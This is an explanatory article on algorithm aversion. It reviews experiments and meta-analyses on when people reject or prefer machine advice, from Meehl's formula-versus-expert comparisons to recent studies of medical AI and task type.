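# Why people prefer their own judgement to a machine's in risky situations, even when the machine is right

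## What it means to reject a machine that is right

People often choose their own judgement over a machine's, even when the machine has the better record. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It matters most when a wrong decision could have serious consequences, such as when a doctor reads a scan, a judge decides on bail, or a pilot receives a collision-avoidance instruction to descend. The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name used a lower-stakes decision that shows this choice in a simple form.

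Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play a business school admissions officer. Participants used eight facts about each applicant, including test scores and work experience, to forecast how well the applicant had eventually done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, yet many participants chose their own. The model was clearly the better forecaster, but it still missed the five-percentile range more than eight times in ten.

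Researchers use the word "algorithm" broadly. Dietvorst and colleagues meant any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that researchers also apply the word to robo-advisers, chatbots and expert systems. A machine may act as well as advise, as a car does when it brakes by itself. The admissions officers had to choose one method for all ten forecasts. Outside the laboratory, people more often deal with the machine one case at a time and can override it, which means replacing, reversing or blocking its decision or recommendation.

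### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

A single piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Under-reliance means rejecting correct machine advice, and over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person may distrust a system but still rely on it because they have no choice.

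Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking it against other evidence. With warning systems, this can happen in two ways. A driver may follow wrong advice by braking hard on a false alarm, which is a warning or an intervention when there is no danger. A driver may also rely on the system to warn of danger and hit a stopped lorry when no warning comes.

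Researchers do not all use the same labels for the four combinations of correct or wrong advice, accepted or rejected. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study coded rejecting correct AI advice as "algorithm aversion" and accepting wrong AI advice as "automation bias". By these definitions, cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of trials and automation bias in 3.9 per cent, compared with 45.1 and 9.0 per cent for the public.

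The 44 per cent figure probably greatly overstates how often participants rejected good advice. The paper describes a filter for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' percentages rest on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice (236 cadets with five such rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, makes 519). If these are the same rounds, the count includes every round in which a cadet named the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and sensibly kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues also caution that a participant who does not switch may be confident in the first answer without distrusting the machine.

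When a person and a machine agree, an observer can't tell from the final answer whether the person can distinguish good advice from bad. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore use two measures that exclude these cases. One is how often people who start with the wrong answer switch to the machine's correct one, and the other is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the machine's advice is wrong. Both measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, and workplaces seldom record that first answer.

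### The strict and the broad definition of algorithm aversion

In the strict sense, algorithm aversion is choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's despite knowing that the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst and colleagues meant this by the term, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, which covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018, likewise describes reluctance to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". The definition requires that the machine is better and that the person has reason to know it. The West Point experiment met neither condition. The experimenters randomly made the advice right in about half the rounds, while the cadets had classified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in unhurried practice. Nobody had told the cadets that the AI was the better judge. A cadet who rejected a correct recommendation under-relied on it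 in that round, but did not show algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

The broad definition drops both conditions. It took over after studies found that people could be averse to an algorithm they had never seen perform, according to *algorithm aversion*, an encyclopaedia entry from the German research institute bidt. *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020), a review of 84 experiments, treats aversion as a biased assessment. People may show it by choosing humans over algorithms, seeking human help more often, or judging the same action more kindly when a human performed it. A patient who prefers a doctor to an equally accurate computer is averse to algorithms on this definition but not on the strict one, because the computer was no better.

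A dispute over medical AI shows how much the wording matters. In 2019 Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge published ten experiments on whether people accept medical care from a computer. In three of them, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker implants, participants marked on a seven-point scale which of two providers they preferred. The first provider was always human. The second was human for some participants and a computer for others, and its record was equal to the first's, somewhat better or much better. The researchers concluded that people resisted the computer even when it performed better.

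Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined the published averages and disagreed. Wherever the computer had the better record, the averages ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, on the computer's side of the midpoint of 4. On average, then, participants who knew the computer was better preferred it, which is the opposite of strict aversion. But their preference was weaker than other participants' preference for a better human, and under the broad definition, that difference counts as aversion.

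Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that, all else equal, being a machine counts against a provider, not that patients always refuse one. They said a good enough record or price can make up for it. In another of their experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in type (human or machine), accuracy and cost. Type influenced their choices most, accuracy almost as much, and cost far less. But the accuracies ranged only from 81 to 87 per cent, and a wider range would presumably have made accuracy more influential.

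Patients can rate a machine lower because it is a machine and still choose it when it is better. A finding of "aversion" in the broad sense therefore does not show that people reject machines they know to be better, which is the only kind of refusal that is, on the face of it, a mistake.

The opposite finding is called algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. The term comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. The same person can show both appreciation and aversion. If she gives an algorithm a weight of 0.4 and a stranger a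 weight of 0.3, she appreciates algorithms by this measure, but she still relies mostly on her own estimate, and she loses accuracy if the algorithm is much better than she is. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, attribute part of the conflict between the two sets of findings to researchers not agreeing on what the terms mean or how to measure them.

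### Machine against whom?

Studies also differ in what they set against the machine, and readers easily run the results together.

The admissions officers chose between a machine and themselves. Those who chose themselves may have disliked the machine, but they may equally have been confident in their own ability or wanted to stay in charge. To see whether the result depended on people choosing their own judgement, Dietvorst and colleagues ran another version with 354 people, each of whom saw the same forecasts and results as one participant in the original experiment. They then chose between the model and that earlier participant. They bet on the model more often than the original participants had when the alternative was their own judgement. Comparing two separate experiments requires some caution, but the difference suggests that aversion is stronger in people whose own judgement the machine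 would replace.

Patients who choose between a doctor and a computer are comparing two kinds of expert. They are not weighing the computer against their own judgement, since few of them could screen themselves for skin cancer. Their choice is also weak evidence of what the doctor would do if the computer contradicted her.

A further comparison is between a machine that decides alone and the same machine under human-in-the-loop oversight, where a person must approve, or can stop, its decisions. In one of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, the reluctance to use medical AI went away when a human oversaw its decisions. People who ask for such oversight may well believe that the machine is the better judge. They are refusing to let it act alone, but they might still take its advice over a doctor's. Public support for human oversight is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion in the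 strict sense.

### Right on average and right in this case

A machine's record covers many cases, so a person who overrides it in one case can accept that it is better on average and still believe, without contradiction, that it is wrong this time. We can calculate how often such a belief is likely to be true.

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person is right in 80. Each case has two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and the errors are independent, so the person is right 80 per cent of the time whether the machine is right or wrong. The person is then right in 72 of the 90 cases the machine gets right and in 8 of the 10 it gets wrong.

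| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| **Machine wrong** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

When there are only two possible answers, the person and the machine agree if both are right or both are wrong. They agree in 74 cases and disagree in 26. In those 26, the machine is right 18 times and the person 8 times, so a person who is right 80 per cent of the time overall is right only 31 per cent of the time when the machine disagrees. The person can easily miss this, because they may feel as sure as in any other case, and being sure has usually meant being right. But the disagreement is evidence that they are wrong this time.

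If the person never overrides the machine, the pair gets 90 cases right. If the person overrides it at every disagreement, the score falls to 80, the same as the person would get alone. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 85. A person who overrode the machine only in the 8 cases where it was wrong and they were right would raise the score to 98. Both get the last 2 cases wrong, so no choice between their answers could raise the score further.

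Most people would fall somewhere between these. Let *h* be the share of the 8 exceptions that the person overrides, and *f* the share of the other 18 disagreements that the person overrides by mistake. The score is then

90 + 8*h* − 18*f*.

If a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person might disagree with it in 26, with the machine right in 18 of those and the person right in 8. Overriding the machine then improves accuracy only if, among these disagreements, the person is more than 2.25 times (18/8) as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. Someone who overrides it in ten of them and is right in six gets 92 of the 100 cases right. Someone who picks the ten at random will be right in about three and get about 86 right overall. This calculation treats every error as equally bad. The threshold changes where a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless biopsy.

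Assuming that the two make errors independently is generous to the person, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. If the person failed in every case in which the machine failed, they would disagree in 10 cases and the machine would be right in all of them. If they never failed in the same case, they would disagree in 30 cases and the machine would be right in 20. The machine is therefore right in at least two-thirds of disagreements, however much their errors overlap.

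A person needs some way to recognise the cases where the machine is wrong, and a general sense of being good at the job does not provide one. The most obvious way is through private information, which is anything the person knows about a case that the machine does not. A nurse who knows that two blood samples were swapped has an excellent reason to reject a diagnosis based on one of them, however good the machine's record. But private information does not guarantee good overrides. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents an economic model of workers who have both private information and an algorithm's signal. The less skilled workers would forecast better by following the algorithm, but they sometimes override it because following it would make them look less able. An employer who sees only the override cannot tell whether the worker was protecting their reputation or knew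 something the machine did not.

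## The view that rejecting a better machine is a costly mistake

The oldest view of algorithm aversion is that it is a mistake that harms people. If a formula predicts reoffending better than a parole board does, a board that prefers its own judgement will release dangerous prisoners or hold harmless ones more often than it needs to. Supporters of this view rely on comparisons between formulas and experts that go back to the 1920s, and on more recent experiments about why people reject formulas.

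### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its modern form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated the information about a case from the method of combining it. A clinician combines the information in their head, perhaps after talking with colleagues. A clerk uses an equation or a table, so the same information always produces the same prediction. An equation can include a nurse's impression as easily as a test score, so Meehl was asking only which method of combining the information predicts better.

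He found about 20 studies that had tried both. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each, such as the crime, the person's age and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The count covered everyone, but the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.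 These were presumably the harder ones, so the comparison probably overstates the psychiatrists' accuracy.

A 1941 study by Wittman found a much wider gap in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale added up 30 weighted ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination. Some ratings were highly impressionistic, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement, based on earlier research. The scale was right for 85 per cent of the patients who did not improve, and the psychiatric staff were right for 49 per cent. Over all 343 patients, the figures work out at about 81 and 45 per cent.

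For *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and three colleagues later searched for every comparison of this kind in health and human behaviour. They found 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. The clinicians had extra information in most of them, and the formula never used a fact that the clinicians lacked. The researchers counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. The studies that favoured the clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and experienced clinicians did little better against the formula than inexperienced ones. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

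A formula rarely does worse than an expert, but in about half of the studies it did not do clearly better either. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count these ties for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. The savings are a good reason for a hospital to use the formula, but a weaker reason to call overriding it dangerous, since a doctor who replaces a formula with an equally accurate judgement makes patients no worse off on average.

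### Why a fixed formula does better

Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined how crude a formula could be and still beat an expert. The formulas were linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a fact about the case, on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight that fact receives. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried giving every fact the same weight, and drawing the weights at random after fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. In another kind of model, the researchers imitated the judge by finding the fixed weights that best reproduced the judge's own predictions, then used those weights in the judge's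 place.

The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in five datasets. A correlation of 0 means the predictions had no linear relation to the outcomes, and 1 means they had a perfect positive one.

| Outcome to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
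| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of an ellipse under a secret formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The .19 for a university admissions committee is one of the shakier figures because it rests on only 23 students. All of them had already been admitted, which probably lowers the correlation because the weakest applicants are missing. But equal weights beat the judges in every row.

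It may seem odd that an imitation of a judge can beat the judge, since it has no knowledge that the judge lacks. The explanation is that people do not apply their own rules consistently. An admissions officer may give the same file a higher mark after a run of weak applicants than after a run of strong ones. Suppose that each prediction is the result of the officer's usual rule plus a random amount that has nothing to do with how the applicant turns out. Then

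officer's correlation with the outcome = rule's correlation with the outcome × *R*,

where *R* is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the rule's. If the rule alone would reach .50 and *R* is .8, the officer reaches only .40. Someone who applied the rule mechanically would have an *R* of 1 and lose nothing.

This calculation assumes that the officer's departures from the rule carry no information about the outcome. If experts departed from their usual rules mainly because they had noticed something important, they would be more accurate than models of their own judgement, but they seldom were. Dawes reports that in the study of psychosis and neurosis, the models were more accurate than 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they imitated.

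Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the particular weights that experts use seem to add little. Most of the gain comes from applying some sensible set of weights the same way every time. Dawes and Corrigan write that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". Equal weights can even beat weights fitted to past cases if those cases are few, because the fitted weights then partly reflect chance. Dawes suggests that fitting may need 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the model.

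Experts are still needed to identify the relevant features of a case, even if they are poor at combining them into a prediction. In one study, doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features they had coded did predict survival. Meehl compared combining information statistically to a supermarket checkout, where the clerk adds up the prices instead of guessing the total by looking at the trolley.

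### What people do after watching a model make mistakes

Professionals who could have used formulas were nevertheless reluctant to do so. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors". No clinician had ever been shown to do better. Obvious errors justify abandoning a formula only if its replacement makes fewer or less serious ones.

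Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing a machine make mistakes turns people against it. In their admissions experiment, they randomly divided participants into four groups before anyone chose between the model's forecasts and their own. One group made 15 unpaid practice forecasts and learned after each how well the student had actually done. Another saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. A third did both, so they could compare the model's errors with their own. The control group did neither before choosing.

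The researchers then repeated the design with a task on which the model had a much larger advantage. Online participants, 410 in one experiment and 1,036 in a repeat, forecast a US state's rank among the 50 by number of departing airline passengers. They were given five facts about the state, including its population rank and its number of major airports. Some completed ten practice rounds first, and others had none. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecast or their own on a single round. An exact forecast earned a dollar, and each rank of error cost 15 cents.

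| | Admissions task | Airline task |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's correlation with outcomes** | .53 | .92 |
| **Participants' correlation with outcomes** | .16 | .69 |
| **Participants' extra error compared with the model** | 15–29% | 90–97% |

In every experiment that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across all the experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and the model had the smaller average error for 610 of them. Even these 610 were less willing to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The exception was the smaller airline experiment, but the larger repeat found the difference again. Seeing a human's forecasts did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the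 human.

Some participants may not have realised that the model was more accurate than they were. Participants received feedback one case at a time, and in the first admissions experiment the model's average error was 23 percentiles, close to their own 27. This explanation is less plausible for the airline task, where participants' errors were about twice as large as the model's.

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. In the first admissions experiment, confidence in the model, rated from 1 to 5, averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen it forecast and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in themselves stayed near 2.6 whether or not they had practised. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a human perform lowered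 confidence in the human in only one. People who were equally confident in both usually chose the human.

In the larger airline experiment, it was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, because they had started out expecting far too much of it. People with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly and expected to rank 17 exactly themselves, but the true figures were 6 and 2. Those who watched the model cut their estimate for it to about 15, and those who practised alone cut their estimate for themselves to about 8. Both estimates were still far too high. Since people had also expected more of the model than of themselves, part of what looks like harsher judgement of machines may be greater disappointment.

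People made their mistake when they chose whose forecasts to bet on. In the first admissions experiment, participants who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated, on average, that the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, and that they themselves would 32 per cent of the time. But across the experiments, people who had watched the model mostly bet on the human. This comes close to algorithm aversion in the strict sense, although an average can hide people who sincerely thought they were better than the model.

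In the airline experiment, seeing the model make mistakes put some people off it even when they thought it more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Among these participants, 55 per cent of those who had watched the model chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not. The drop was modest, and most of the group still chose the model, but it counts against the idea that people accept a worse average because they think a human has a better chance of being exactly right.

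Wounded pride does not fully explain the result either. When Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model and an earlier participant, watching the model still made people less likely to choose it, even though their own ability was not in question. But the aversion was weaker than when people bet on themselves, so confidence in their own judgement probably also played a part. Another experiment, with 206 people who had all seen both sets of forecasts, also suggests this. Fewer people chose the model when the researchers paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles instead of 5. The easier target did not change how much people trusted the model, but it made them more confident in themselves.

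Many participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Grove and Meehl describe a study that tested this belief by asking judges to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. The judges received immediate feedback on 861 cases and still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave equal weight to four variables. Feedback can also improve a formula, because a statistician who learns that a fact was left out can add it, and the formula will then use it every time.

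### How much room to leave for overrides

Even the strongest supporters of formulas accept that people should sometimes override them. In Meehl's own example, a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously ignore the formula, because he or she has information that the formula doesn't include.

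Grove and Meehl argue that professionals far too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding a prediction. The professor's cast is a good reason to override one because it is almost certain that he is wearing it and that people in hip casts do not go to the cinema. A parole board that senses remorse in a prisoner has a much weaker reason. The remorse may not be real, and even if it is, nobody may know how much it reduces reoffending.

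Grove and Meehl support this with the arithmetic from the earlier example of 100 cases. If an expert is less accurate than a formula overall, the formula must be right more often than the expert when the two disagree. They conclude that experts' exceptions tend to be wrong, and that experts overlook this because they remember the cases in which they would have corrected the formula's mistake.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that the arithmetic proves less than that about deliberate overrides. Many disagreements arise only because the expert weighs the same facts inconsistently. Those disagreements could worsen the expert's record even if the expert's deliberate exceptions were usually right. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these disagreements from deliberate exceptions. If such research showed that deliberate exceptions help, they would have experts generally follow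 the formula and set a "high threshold" for overriding it.

Dawes adds a moral argument. A committee that admits an applicant with a low score because of some special talent also turns away someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The committee sees only the person it helped. The same is true wherever places are scarce, as with beds in intensive care. Dawes argues that people who trust an interview or a quick look at a file over a better formula are guilty of "cognitive conceit" and harm the people they are supposed to serve.

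### Limits of the 2015 experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues say that algorithm aversion is costly for society, but their participants risked very little. They could earn at most $10 from their forecasts in the laboratory and $1 online, and a bad forecast hurt nobody else. So the experiments cannot show whether people would behave the same way if a life depended on the choice.

The participants were also laypeople. Those in the laboratory were 21 to 24 years old on average and were simulating a job that admissions officers spend years doing. They had the same facts as the model and could not find out more, so they had no private information to justify overriding it. The older studies included doctors, psychologists and parole boards, but they mainly measured how accurate these professionals were, not whether they would reject a formula after seeing it do better.

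Finally, participants had to choose the model or the human outright. They could not follow the model nine times and overrule it once, although Grove and Meehl would allow an expert to do roughly that with a good enough reason. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Some of those who rejected the model in 2015 may therefore have been willing to take its advice if they could keep some say in the result.

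## The view that people have no general dislike of machines

Many people welcome a machine's advice when they can still make the final decision. Some researchers therefore think that people have no general dislike of machines, and that people's reactions depend on the task and on who would otherwise do it. The same person might trust a program more than a stranger to guess someone's weight from a photograph, but trust a doctor more than a program to check a mole. On this view, the people who turned against a forecasting model in the 2015 experiments were reacting to mistakes they had just watched it make.

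### Measuring how far people follow advice

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants make an estimate, read some advice and then estimate again. Researchers calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 152, they have moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds and given the advice a weight of 0.45. Keeping the first guess gives the advice a weight of 0, and adopting the advice gives it a weight of 1. The measure is undefined when the first guess matches the advice.

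People usually move their estimates only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's advice. They would generally do better to move halfway, because averaging two people's guesses cancels out some of their errors. People who give little weight to a machine's advice may therefore only be showing the usual reluctance to take advice. To find out whether people mind that the adviser is a machine, researchers need to compare how they respond to the same advice from a machine and from a person.

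Logg and colleagues changed only the label on the advice. In their first experiment, everyone estimated a man's weight and received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some participants read that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers then used the same method for forecasts of songs' chart positions and of how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another.

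| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Forecasting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people in all three tasks, even when predicting attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to people.

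Participants who preferred the algorithm's advice to other people's still gave it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants knew that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. By the usual benchmark, they should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1, which means adopting its figure outright. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell much further short of the benchmark with the algorithm.

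### When the alternative is one's own estimate

Logg and colleagues also borrowed the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments. Before anyone had made or seen an estimate, they asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant. So at least part of the apparent aversion to machines seems to come from people's high opinion of themselves.

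Even so, two-thirds of them preferred the machine to themselves. This is consistent with the 2015 findings because, as Logg and colleagues point out, people in those experiments who had not seen the model make forecasts either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start out well disposed towards algorithms and become less so when they see them make mistakes. Logg and colleagues argue that people often have to decide without such feedback, since forecasts about wars or the climate may take years to check. But a driver learns about a false alarm within seconds, so the results for people who have never seen a machine fail may not apply to drivers who use one every day.

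Experience in forecasting also changed the result. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 laypeople. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast three events. The laypeople gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

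The professionals discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms, so their behaviour looks more like a general resistance to advice than a dislike of machines. The evidence that discounting advice made them less accurate is weaker than it seems, because it rests on only three forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to an event happening and to it not happening. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible.

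| Event | Advice | Happened? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, but answering "50 per cent" each time would have scored 0.50. Mixing the advice with their own estimates evidently helped the laypeople more than ignoring it helped the professionals. But because the advice was so uneven, the result may be due more to these particular events than to any general disadvantage of disregarding algorithms.

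### Tasks that seem to need a human

People do turn away from machines for some tasks. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, the researchers ran online advertisements for financial and dating advice and counted how many people clicked. For financial advice, 1.8 per cent clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6 per cent when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 per cent. These people did not know they were in an experiment about machines, but clicking on an advertisement does not show that someone would follow the advice.

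Castelo and colleagues explain the difference by how objective a task seems. People regard a task as objective if it depends on measurable facts, and as subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition. They expect machines to be logical but to lack emotion and intuition, so they trust machines less with subjective tasks. Evidence that a machine performs better also persuades them less for these tasks.

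The same task can seem more or less objective depending on its description. In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Reliance averaged 0.41 when the researchers said that numerical indicators drove stock prices, and 0.22 when they said that feelings and intuition did. The gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had first read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* similarly reports that more people clicked on an advertisement for a dating-advice algorithm when the advertisement said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date.

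The view that people have no general dislike of machines allows that they may dislike machines more often than they like them. Castelo's participants usually trusted humans more. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which repeated the trust ratings with language models in place of people, reports that the human participants were averse to algorithms in 77 per cent of the tasks. That percentage depends on which tasks the researchers included, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for algorithms.

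Medicine relies on measurable facts, but patients may find it very personal. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use care from a machine than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that a machine will miss what is different about the patient.

Several of their experiments support this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, or when participants considered care for someone else. A general dislike of machines can't easily explain the last result, since the machine was the same whoever the patient was. Longoni and colleagues suspect that some patients would even prefer a machine for a stigmatised condition, such as a sexually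 transmitted disease.

A worry about uniqueness is partly a belief about accuracy, because patients who think a machine's record comes from people unlike them may accept the record and still doubt that it applies to them. This could explain why a better record did not make a machine as attractive as an equally good human. Still, Pezzo and Beckstead note that in the experiments on skin cancer screening, triage and pacemakers, the difference between the providers' records affected preferences two to three times as much as whether the second provider was a human or a machine. Provider type mattered slightly more than accuracy in the experiment that also varied cost, but there the providers' accuracy differed by at most six percentage points.

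### Pooling the experiments

Two large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, appeared in 2025. Both express each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between people's average responses to a machine and to a human, divided by the standard deviation of those responses. *d* is positive when people favour the machine and negative when they favour the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.21 means a randomly chosen response to the human is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the machine about 56% of the time.

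In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders tested this by rating the task in each study on both points. The average effect was *d* = 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held, and *d* = −0.50, against it, in the other cases.

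The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average for each combination after the researchers removed eight extreme results:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Forecasting a product's sales belongs in the top left cell, and diagnosing skin cancer in the top right. The same task can belong in different cells for different people. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter sees sorting CVs as impersonal work, while the applicants see it as very personal.

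The pattern fits the view that reactions depend on the task, and it held when the researchers used different cut-off points and left out weaker studies. But the capability ratings came from coders, not from the participants in the experiments. The coders may have shared the participants' intuitions about which jobs suit machines, in which case the framework partly describes a preference instead of explaining it. The framework also can't predict the result of a single experiment precisely. In the top left cell, the researchers would expect 80 per cent of new results to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes slight aversion.

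Qin and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much they involved logical reasoning or emotion, but none of the combinations they tested significantly predicted appreciation. This fits poorly with Castelo's account, although an objective task is not quite the same as a logical one. People may accept that a task calls for analysis and still think a human analyst would do it better.

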